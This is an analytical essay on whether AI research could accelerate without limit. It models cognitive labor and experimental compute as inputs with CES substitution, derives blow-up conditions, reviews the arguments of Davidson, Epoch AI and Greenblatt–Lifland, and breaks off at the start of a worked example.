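# Cognitive labor, experimental compute and the slower input: when AI research can accelerate without limit

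## The inputs to AI research and what counts as an explosion

AI research has two main inputs. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and planning done by people or AI systems. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use for trial training runs and tests of new methods. If AI systems take over the cognitive labor, each improvement in AI adds to the labor available for producing the next one, and progress might drive its own acceleration. This is usually called an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as the compression of years of advances into months or less.

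Experimental compute is one of the main reasons to doubt that AI research can accelerate without limit. Suppose that a laboratory gains a million AI researchers, each better than the best people in the field, but no more chips for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, start from nearly the same case and observe that experts disagree wildly about how much faster the laboratory would make progress. A million is a plausible number, although leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research at running costs like today's, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

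The argument for an explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The economic tools for analyzing this argument came later. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output requires every task in a set, so essential tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from the rest.

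### What thinking does and what chips do

Suppose a team suspects that a change to the training recipe would let a language model reach the same quality with less computing. The cognitive labor consists of coming up with the idea, checking it against earlier results, writing the code, choosing the model sizes for the trial and interpreting the results. To get those results, the team uses chips to train several small models with the change and several without it, then perhaps a larger pair, because a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one.

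Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give arguments on both sides of how far extra cognitive labor can replace experiments. A team with more labor can choose better ideas, design its tests more carefully and use a small model to answer questions that a hastier team would test on a large one. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and some tests take a great deal of compute. The sceptic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that nobody can work out in advance which methods will succeed, so past a certain point, adding more AI systems to code up experiments makes little difference.

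A laboratory divides its stock of chips, K, among several uses. One part, K_res, runs experiments. Another, K_inf, runs the AI researchers ("inf" stands for inference, the running of a model after its training). Most of the rest is used to serve customers and to do the final training runs for the models the company releases. The chips that run the million AI researchers are therefore unavailable for their experiments.

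Public figures on this split are poor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training. Whitfill and Wu use a 1:3 ratio of research compute to training compute, based on a press report about the same company and year. These figures can hardly both be right unless they rest on very different definitions of an experiment and a training run. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of compute used to run AI researchers.

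Better software increases the research each chip can support. Cognitive efficiency, A_cog, is the cognitive labor that one unit of physical compute supplies, and experimental efficiency, A_exp, is the useful experimentation that one unit supplies. Once AI systems do all the research, effective labor is L = A_cog × K_inf and effective experimental compute is E = A_exp × K_res. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and only the efficiencies grow. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because a laboratory can deploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

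### From research effort to progress

Most economic models of the process use some form of one equation, the idea production equation:

dA/dt = A^φ F^λ

Here A is an efficiency such as A_cog, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, and F is research effort, the combined effect of effective labor and effective experimental compute. (A constant in front would only change the unit of time.)

The parallel-effort exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when more effort is applied at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains the shortfall by comparing research with a factory. A factory with twice as much of every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams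 that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would have.

The idea exponent φ measures how progress depends on the level already reached. At φ = 1, a constant effort raises A by a constant percentage each year. Below 1 the percentage shrinks as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Dividing the equation by A makes this visible:

(dA/dt)/A = F^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

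β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With φ = 0.6, β is 0.4, and each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by about a quarter unless effort rises to compensate.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, provided that effort grows at a steady pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole. For AI software, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are higher, between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields of AI, though the uncertainty is wide enough that values below 1 remain possible.

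### When growth blows up

Now close the loop, and let effort rise in step with efficiency, so that F = A. This is generous. It fits a world in which labor alone drives research, or one in which experiments become more efficient as fast as AI researchers do. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^p, with p = φ + λ. Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating from a starting value of 1 gives, for any p other than 1:

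A^(1−p) = 1 − (p − 1)t

If p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1). The left-hand side is 1 divided by a positive power of A, so it can be zero only if A is infinite. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called blow-up. For dA/dt = A^1.2, it happens at t = 1/0.2 = 5. If p is exactly 1, the integral is a logarithm and A = e^t, which is exponential growth at a constant percentage rate. If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

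| Time | A when p = 0.8 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.65 units of time and each later one takes 13 percent less than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five units. The length of a unit depends on the starting pace. If efficiency initially triples every year, one unit is about eleven months and blow-up comes after roughly four and a half years. The three paths also lie close together at first, so they are hard to tell apart from early data.

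Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit that the equation omits will stop the acceleration before the date when the equation gives an infinite value, but the model can still be a good one if it fits over a large range of capabilities up to that point. In practice, then, blow-up means acceleration that lasts until something outside the model stops it.

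Researchers use "explosion" to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and chips. The two conditions coincide when dA/dt is a fixed power of A, but Ord shows that other equations give faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances within months, which specifies the speed of progress but not its long-run course.

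Either kind of explosion can occur without the other. With p = 1.01, growth blows up, but only after 100 units of time, and for most of that period it would look like ordinary exponential growth. A laboratory whose progress suddenly became ten times faster and then slowed could make several years of advances in a few months, even with p below 1 throughout. The value of p determines whether growth blows up in the long run. How much growth speeds up before it reaches a limit is a separate question, and it may be more pressing for people who live through the speed-up.

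The equation covers gains in efficiency but not in intelligence. If A_cog grows without limit, the laboratory can run any number of copies of its AI researchers, but each copy is no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labor explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether leaving out intelligence leads to an underestimate or an overestimate. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little, and nobody has good data on how intelligence converts into research output.

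Whitfill and Wu write the condition for blow-up as a sum, φ + λ > 1, while Ho and Whitfill write it as a ratio, r = λ/β > 1, where β = 1 − φ. The two are equivalent when φ is below 1, because subtracting φ from both sides of the sum gives λ > β, and dividing by β gives the ratio. When φ is 1 or more, β is zero or negative and the ratio loses its meaning, but growth then holds its pace or accelerates even with constant effort. Ord uses the letter r differently, for the exponent p. With φ and λ both at 0.6, his r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. When φ is below 1, the two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, but they are not interchangeable.

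### How readily labor replaces experiments

All of this treated effort F as a single quantity that keeps pace with A. The laboratory with a million AI researchers and no new chips has plenty of L and the same E as before, so its progress depends on how F combines them. Whitfill and Wu use the standard economic form, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

F = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

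The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of experiments relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When labor becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

As σ falls to 0, ρ goes to minus infinity and F becomes the smaller of E and L, so the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, F = E^γ L^(1−γ), in which extra labor always helps but doubling it less than doubles effort. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and as σ goes to infinity F becomes a weighted sum of E and L, so enough labor can make up for any lack of experiments.

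Suppose E and L both start at 1, γ is one half, and labor alone rises a thousandfold, roughly the increase from thousands of researchers to millions. The last column below shows the immediate speed of progress, calculated from effort with λ = 0.6.

| σ | Inputs are | Research effort F | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | perfect complements | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | complements | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 32 | 8 |
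| 2 | substitutes | 266 | 29 |
| infinite | perfect substitutes | 500 | 42 |

The same workforce makes research 1.5 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 29 times as fast at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, another million researchers would add almost nothing, because the fixed supply of experiments caps effort at 2.

These figures depend on σ staying constant while the ratio of labor to experiments changes a thousandfold, far more than any laboratory has tried. Whitfill and Wu list the CES form among their analysis's simplifications. Cunningham and colleagues do not commit to a formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine, because the right formula depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI researchers differ from human ones, which are both poorly understood.

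## What happens when only cognitive labor grows

The compute bottleneck objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, no matter how much labor AI provides. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, make this objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

They think a self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they find it more plausible that research needs both thought and data from experiments. Among the software fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but admit that it doesn't show how far labor can replace them. If labor and experiments are complements,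 the acceleration lasts only until the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, and then someone has to make and install more chips. AI could speed that up too, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond.

How soon the shortage arrives depends on σ, and Epoch's researchers knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing. They conclude that, at this value, the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also point out that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much of research without any dramatic acceleration. This second argument is weaker because it concerns how research tasks complement each other, and because the essay appeared before April 2025, when AI coding tools were fairly new. Epoch AI rates the evidence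 as low quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more. The question remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI researchers replace human ones, mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labor and leaves a full account to future research.

### Blow-up with a fixed supply of experiments

Whitfill and Wu turn the objection into a model. The stock of chips stays constant and experiments gain no efficiency, so E stays constant as well. Then someone builds an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. With H for human labor, A for cognitive efficiency, and units chosen so that one unit of A × K_inf does the work of one person, effective labor is L = H + A × K_inf. As A rises, the human part becomes negligible and L grows in proportion to A. The idea production equation becomes:

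dA/dt = A^φ F(E, A × K_inf)^λ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ in the CES function shrinks toward zero as L grows, and research effort approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × E. Near the ceiling, effort is practically constant, so dA/dt is a constant times A^φ. This is the equation dA/dt = A^p again, with p = φ, so growth blows up only if φ is above 1. The value of λ doesn't affect this condition, and the exact shape of the CES function doesn't either, because any formula that keeps effort below some limit leads to the same condition.

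At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, effort can grow without limit. Compute's share, ε, is the percentage by which effort rises when experiments rise by one percent, and here it equals the weight γ. Effort is E^ε L^(1−ε), so it grows in proportion to A^(1−ε). Raising it to the power λ gives p = φ + λ(1 − ε). When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and the labor term becomes much larger than the experiment term as A grows. Effort then grows in proportion to A, as it would if labor were the only input.

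| σ | Effort as A grows | Growth blows up if | p when φ = λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | proportional to A^(1−ε) | φ + λ(1 − ε) > 1 | 0.9 (with ε = 0.5) |
| above 1 | proportional to A | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |

Epoch's researchers had earlier examined the condition for σ above 1 in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, where returns to research greater than one could lead to hyperbolic growth. They later objected, in effect, that they had used the condition from the wrong row of the table.

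In the Cobb-Douglas row, the answer can depend on compute's share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labor accounts for around 70 percent of research and development spending. If that figure carried over to AI research, ε would be 0.3 and p would be 1.02, just enough for blow-up. But the figure describes research in general, and AI laboratories use far more computing than most. With ε = 0.5, the same φ and λ give p = 0.9, which is too low. Dividing the condition by β gives r(1 − ε) > 1, so with equal shares the return to research has to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are all below 2.

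If σ is below 1, a blow-up requires φ above 1, which is hard to believe because A would then blow up even without AI researchers. If a laboratory froze both its human staff and its chips, its research effort would be constant, and dA/dt would be a constant times A^φ, as it is near the ceiling. With φ at 1.2, the laboratory would still follow the blow-up path for p = 1.2. Each advance would have to make the next one so much easier that percentage growth kept rising with no extra effort. Whitfill and Wu call this fairly implausible, though not impossible. They therefore think the prospects of a software-only explosion depend heavily on whether σ is above or below 1, and their own estimates from company spending fall on both sides.

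### How high the ceiling is

A ceiling rules out blow-up unless φ is above 1, but the ceiling could be twice today's effort or a thousand times it. In his Forethought research note on the objection, Tom Davidson calculates the ceiling with equal weights (γ = 0.5) and with labor and experiments both starting at 1. As labor L goes to infinity, effort approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(1/|ρ|). The ceiling is therefore 32 times today's effort at ρ = −0.2, 4 times at ρ = −0.5 and 2 times at ρ = −1.

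| ρ | σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Effort with 100,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson treats these ceilings as the maximum speed of AI software progress, which amounts to setting λ = 1. With λ = 0.6, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 8 on speed, and a ceiling of 4 becomes 2.3. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed between 2 and 100 times today's.

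He could not tell how Epoch arrived at "less than an order of magnitude", so he reconstructed the argument from the ceiling of about 6 at ρ = −0.4. The formula gives another way to reach the figure. Let s be labor's current share, the percentage by which effort rises when labor rises by one percent. A one percent rise in A then adds λs percent to the speed of progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β percent, so percentage growth rises only while r × s is above 1. With equal weights, s starts at one half and falls as labor grows. At σ = 0.7 and r = 3, s reaches one third when labor has grown fivefold, and the acceleration ends. For r up to about 3.5, it ends before labor has grown tenfold, and for r of 2 or less it never begins. Epoch's claim is therefore about right if the weights are equal and the manufacturing figure applies to AI research.

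A large burst of progress is still possible. Suppose a laboratory with ρ = −0.2, φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.6, where efficiency had been tripling every year, suddenly gains an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. Efficiency rises 43-fold in the first year, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate. It rises about fourfold in the second year and only two and a half times in the third, which is slower than before the AI researchers arrived. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit in this example, but the first year alone might count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

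### Davidson's counterarguments

Davidson thinks the true ceiling is high because of what a laboratory could do with unlimited talent. It could choose and design better experiments, stop unpromising runs early and tune every layer of its software. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such measures, so he expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck. Those data also show the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. In a then-unpublished survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Davidson considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

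Eight guesses are weak evidence, and a sceptic could accept them and still expect a limit. The sceptic in Davidson's note expects extra AI systems to stop helping past a certain point, and adds that each new idea will take more experiments than the last, so progress will then slow down. Davidson also thinks a sceptic could reasonably just insist on a low maximum speed. In the CES function, smarter researchers only increase L, and the limit holds however large L becomes. To raise the limit, they have to get more information out of each unit of compute, which is a gain in experimental efficiency and changes the model.

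Running smaller experiments is one way to do that. If results from small models predict what will happen in large ones, a laboratory can run many more tests on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which have to grow with the largest current models to be informative. Davidson replies that if these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. That is a fair point about the world as a whole, but a single company can keep its own number of near-frontier experiments steady by raising its research budget in step with the size of its training runs.

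The historical record is also disputed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the team found, from a literature review and small-scale tests, that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. One reader responds that this is false because researchers first developed all three of the largest advances at tiny scale, but concedes that the versions in today's models probably benefited from bigger experiments. The two sides may be describing different stages of the same work, since an idea can start on a few chips and still need many before anyone trusts it in an expensive training run.

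Practitioners' accounts fit that reading. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one participant quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that researchers have long lists of ideas but find it hard to choose among them, because changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Better judgment about which trends will hold is cognitive labor, so on his account AIs doing research could contribute something valuable. But he adds that teams have to keep training big models to learn things they can't learn otherwise. Another suggestion in the discussion is that a laboratory could optimize for a training run about a thousand times smaller than those at the frontier and run plenty of experiments near that size. It would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress,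 so this helps only if research at the smaller scale is fast enough to make up the loss.

Davidson also questions the formula itself, arguing that there may be other routes to progress. When σ is below 1, a CES function implies that the scarcest input limits output, however much the others grow. But AI development might have several routes to progress, and a laboratory would need only one that required few large experiments. It might improve the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, or have models generate data for training better models. Davidson connects this with the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis about why labor and capital seem to replace each other more easily over decades than from one year to the next. New workers at first have to fit into existing methods of production, but over time people invent methods that suit the new mix of labor and capital.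 Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks.

One answer, again from the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, is that some of these alternative routes required large models. A participant asks whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced tool use, prompting or reasoning models, and suspects that such weak models would have given no signal. Reinventing the research process may run into the same problem, because a laboratory has to test whether a new way of doing research works. Davidson's most extreme case against a ceiling, which he credits to Greenblatt, is that infinitely many AI systems could simulate the experiments by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. He admits this is not feasible. The AI systems also run on chips, and working through the arithmetic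 would presumably take far more computing than running the network.

His doubt about extrapolation is harder to answer. Economists typically estimate ρ from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Under the CES function, when labor doubles and experiments stay the same, effort rises by 38 percent at ρ = −0.4 and by 41 percent at ρ = 0. Few data sets could distinguish the two, yet effort can never reach six times its starting level if ρ is −0.4 and has no limit if ρ is 0. Sceptics can reply that substitution might just as well get harder as the ratio becomes extreme. Without better data, Epoch's researchers prefer to start from what economists have measured in other industries.

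Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) in under a year, with no additional hardware. In the fixed-experiment model with ρ = −0.2 and φ = 0.6, even unlimited labor and λ = 1 would raise efficiency only about 900-fold in the first year, starting from the same annual tripling. Reaching 100,000-fold would take a ρ closer to zero, ideas that get harder to find more slowly, or experiments that become more efficient.

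### Whether today's mix of inputs is balanced

All of these ceilings assume that labor and experiments now contribute equally to effort, an assumption that can lead to an absurd conclusion. In a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical one, an economist could set both inputs to 1, take ρ = −0.4 and conclude that extra labor could never make progress more than about six times as fast. Yet our own laboratories, with the same chips and thousands of researchers, are surely far more than six times as fast as this one person.

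The absurdity comes from the starting point. The ceiling, γ^(1/ρ) × E, does not contain L, so it is the same in both worlds. What differs is how far below it each world stands. Dividing the ceiling by current effort gives the remaining room for a speed-up:

room = (1/s_E)^(1/|ρ|)

Here s_E is the share of experiments in effort today, meaning the percentage by which effort would rise if experiments increased by one percent. If our laboratory has 4,000 researchers and s_E is one half, the lone slow researcher supplies one forty-thousandth as much labor as the laboratory does. With only that researcher, s_E is just 1.4 percent, because the researcher can't make use of the chips already there, and the largest possible speed-up is about 41,000-fold. The economist's error was to assume equal shares. The objection doesn't change the condition φ > 1, but it makes the possible speed-up from today's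 level depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

| Share of experiments today | Room at ρ = −0.2 | Room at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 412 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Greenblatt and Lifland develop the objection with three imaginary companies that each have ten million chip-years of computing in total. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and one year. SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all world-class, and 50 years. It represents a laboratory whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. He argues that if losing labor slows progress that much, a comparable gain should speed it up about as much, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at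 least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is about twenty times as fast.

Under the CES function, a large slowdown from having less labor does not imply a large speedup from having more. Counting only hours of work, SlowCorp has 250 times less labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With equal shares at NormalCorp, ρ = −0.4 and λ = 0.6, SlowCorp makes about 11 times less progress, close to Greenblatt's guess, but AutomatedCorp makes only 2.7 times more. Someone can therefore share Greenblatt's intuition about SlowCorp and still believe in a low ceiling on the speedup from additional labor. He and Lifland anticipate this with the example of a wheat farm, where losing 99 percent of the water ruins the harvest but having a hundred times more hardly helps.

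They answer that there is no particular reason for the returns to labor to run out at the level of today's laboratories. Researchers who were 50 times slower could have made the same argument about themselves, and they would have been wrong. Budgeting would explain part of the coincidence if a company hires people and rents chips until another dollar brings the same gain from either. Its share of experiments would then equal compute's share of its research spending. But companies can only choose how many people to hire, and they can't hire researchers who think 50 times as fast.

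A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that today's research practices have adapted to today's ratio of labor to compute. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them. A company that had always had that ratio would have automated much more of its experimentation and would do considerably better. The comparison therefore overstates how much the lack of labor itself slows SlowCorp, and so also how much AutomatedCorp should be expected to gain.

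Greenblatt and Lifland also make a historical argument. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, the year of the image-recognition network AlexNet, and 2025. If the inputs are balanced now and labor in 2012 was a thousandth of its present level, then at ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised effort by only about 1.5 percent, which is hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2, labor's share in 2012 would have been 14 percent, which is low but less absurd. This is evidence against strong complementarity between labor and raw compute. Sceptics in the discussion respond that they never meant raw compute, and that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with it. Their version does not imply that labor was nearly worthless in 2012, but they then have to explain why today's researchers would learn so little from experiments that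 are large by any past standard.

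## When experiments also become more efficient

In the model where only cognitive labor grows, better software gives the laboratory more AI researchers without allowing more experiments. This is odd, because a training method that reaches the same quality with half the computing also halves the computing needed for a trial run, so chips that used to run ten trials a week can now run twenty. Davidson raised this point in the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's study. He argued that when software becomes twice as efficient, both inputs to research double, so a software-only explosion is plausible even if labor and experiments are complements.

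### One efficiency for both inputs

Davidson's simplest version uses a single efficiency, A, for everything the laboratory runs on its chips:

dA/dt = A^φ F(A × K_res, A × K_inf)

The CES function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles effort. F(A × K_res, A × K_inf) therefore equals A × F(K_res, K_inf). The number of chips is fixed, so F(K_res, K_inf) is constant and dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+1). A reaches infinity in finite time whenever φ is above 0, whereas φ had to be above 1 when the supply of experiments was fixed and σ was below 1.

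Davidson's equation has no parallel-effort exponent, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. With λ included, the power of A is φ + λ, so φ must exceed 1 − λ. At λ = 0.6, φ must be above 0.4, which is stricter than Davidson's condition but much weaker than φ > 1. With φ and λ both at 0.6, the exponent p doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

The elasticity σ no longer appears in the condition because labor and experiments grow in the same proportion, so the laboratory always has the same mix of the two and never needs to replace one with the other. The new condition also avoids the old one's awkward implication that a human team of constant size could set off an explosion by itself. At φ = 0.6, the acceleration comes entirely from the growth of the two inputs.

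In the forum page *All of Parker_Whitfill's Comments + Replies*, Whitfill agrees with Davidson but notes the assumption that the same algorithmic progress lets chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments. He finds this fairly reasonable but worth discussing. He adds that letting experiments become more efficient changes the conditions at every σ, not just the one for complements. In the Cobb-Douglas case, compute's share drops out, and φ + λ(1 − ε) > 1 becomes φ + λ > 1.

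### Two efficiencies that grow at different rates

Another participant in the discussion doubted that the two efficiencies would improve together and expected smaller gains for experiments. Most of the computing for experiments goes into training models, while AI researchers use computing for inference, and some improvements help only one of the two. For example, a better way of adjusting a network during training reduces the computing that experiments need, but not the computing needed to run the finished model.

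A third participant thought proportional gains were a better first approximation than no gains. If algorithms become more efficient at both small and large scales, and experiments test incremental changes to models or data, then the compute needed for experiments should fall about as fast as the compute needed for AI labor. The doubter conceded that experiments might come to use more inference over time, as researchers use more of their compute to produce data and less to test new network designs. That would bring the efficiency of experiments closer to that of AI labor.

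Davidson's answer was to give each efficiency its own equation. With a common λ, which Whitfill added, the model is:

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog F^λ

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp F^λ

F = F(A_exp × K_res, A_cog × K_inf)

The same research effort F drives both equations and depends on both efficiencies. Again with λ = 1, Davidson expected an explosion even with σ below 1, as long as φ_cog and φ_exp were both above 0. Whitfill then worked out when A_cog blows up for a general λ, with σ below 1. His intuition was that when the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one limits effort.

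If φ_cog is no larger than φ_exp, cognitive labor is the slower input. Effort eventually grows in proportion to A_cog, so dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(φ_cog + λ), up to a constant. If φ_cog + λ is above 1, A_cog becomes infinite in finite time. Experiments improve at least as fast, so they don't limit this growth.

If φ_cog is larger than φ_exp, experiments are the slower input, and effort eventually follows A_exp. When φ_exp + λ is above 1, experiments blow up on their own, and cognitive labor, which grows faster, must blow up too. When φ_exp + λ is 1 or less, effort stays finite at every date, and A_cog can blow up only if φ_cog is above 1.

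Davidson simplified this to say that A_cog blows up if φ_cog + λ and φ_exp + λ are both above 1, or if φ_cog alone is above 1. He considers the second possibility unrealistic because human effort would then be enough to cause an explosion. If we set it aside, an explosion requires that each input would produce one if it were the only input to research.

When σ is above 1, the faster-growing input determines effort, and Whitfill finds that growth blows up if either of the two sums is above 1. Whether labor and experiments are complements or substitutes therefore matters only when one of them could sustain an explosion and the other could not. If both could, growth blows up at any σ. Whitfill says this changed his mind, and it weakens the conclusion of his study with Wu, in which the prospects of an explosion depended heavily on σ.

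### A proof

The discussion contains the intuition for these results but no proof. The proof below is a reconstruction that also covers the case σ = 1, which Whitfill's comment leaves out.

Both growth equations contain the factor F^λ. Let u be the total of F^λ accumulated since the start, so that du/dt = F^λ. Dividing each growth equation by this one removes time:

dA_cog/du = A_cog^φ_cog and dA_exp/du = A_exp^φ_exp

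When both φs are below 1 and both efficiencies start at 1, integration gives:

A_cog^β_cog = 1 + β_cog u and A_exp^β_exp = 1 + β_exp u

Each efficiency, raised to the power of its own β, grows linearly in u. Since effort depends only on the two efficiencies and the fixed stock of chips, it is also a function of u. The two growth equations have become one:

du/dt = F(K_res × (1 + β_exp u)^(1/β_exp), K_inf × (1 + β_cog u)^(1/β_cog))^λ

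As u becomes large, the right-hand side approaches a constant times u^q for some q. As with dA/dt = A^p, u reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if q is above 1. If labor were the only input, F^λ would grow like u^(λ/β_cog), so q would be r_cog, the return to research for cognitive labor. If experiments were the only input, q would be r_exp. With both inputs, the elasticity determines how r_cog and r_exp combine to give q.

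When σ is below 1, effort lies between the smaller input and a fixed multiple of it. The multiple depends on the weights but not on u, so it doesn't affect the power. So q is the smaller of r_cog and r_exp. When σ = 1, effort is E^ε L^(1−ε), and q is the average of the two returns weighted by compute's share. When σ is above 1, effort lies between a fixed fraction of the larger input and the larger input, so q is the larger of the two returns.

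| σ | Growth blows up if | q when r_cog = 1.5, r_exp = 0.75 | q when r_cog = 1.5, r_exp = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | the smaller r is above 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 1 | ε r_exp + (1 − ε) r_cog > 1 | 1.125 (with ε = 0.5) | 1.35 (with ε = 0.5) |
| above 1 | the larger r is above 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ exceeds 1, so the first and last rows agree with Whitfill's conditions. The proof also shows that the two efficiencies either become infinite on the same date or never do, because each becomes infinite only when u does.

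If φ_cog is above 1, β_cog is negative, so 1 + β_cog u falls to zero at u = 1/(φ_cog − 1), where A_cog becomes infinite. Effort never drops below its starting level, so u reaches this value in finite time however scarce experiments are. This case is the exception in Davidson's statement.

The fixed-experiment model is the special case in which A_exp contributes nothing, as if r_exp were 0. With complements, the smaller r is then 0, so growth cannot blow up. At σ = 1, the condition becomes (1 − ε) r_cog > 1, as before. Partial gains in experimental efficiency help at σ = 1, where a high r_cog can make up for a low r_exp, but with complements they do not change the long-run outcome until r_exp passes 1.

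### A worked example

Suppose λ and φ_cog are both 0.6, and E and L are perfect complements, so effort equals the smaller of the two. Both efficiencies and both allocations of chips start at 1. Cognitive labor could sustain an explosion by itself, because φ_cog + λ = 1.2.

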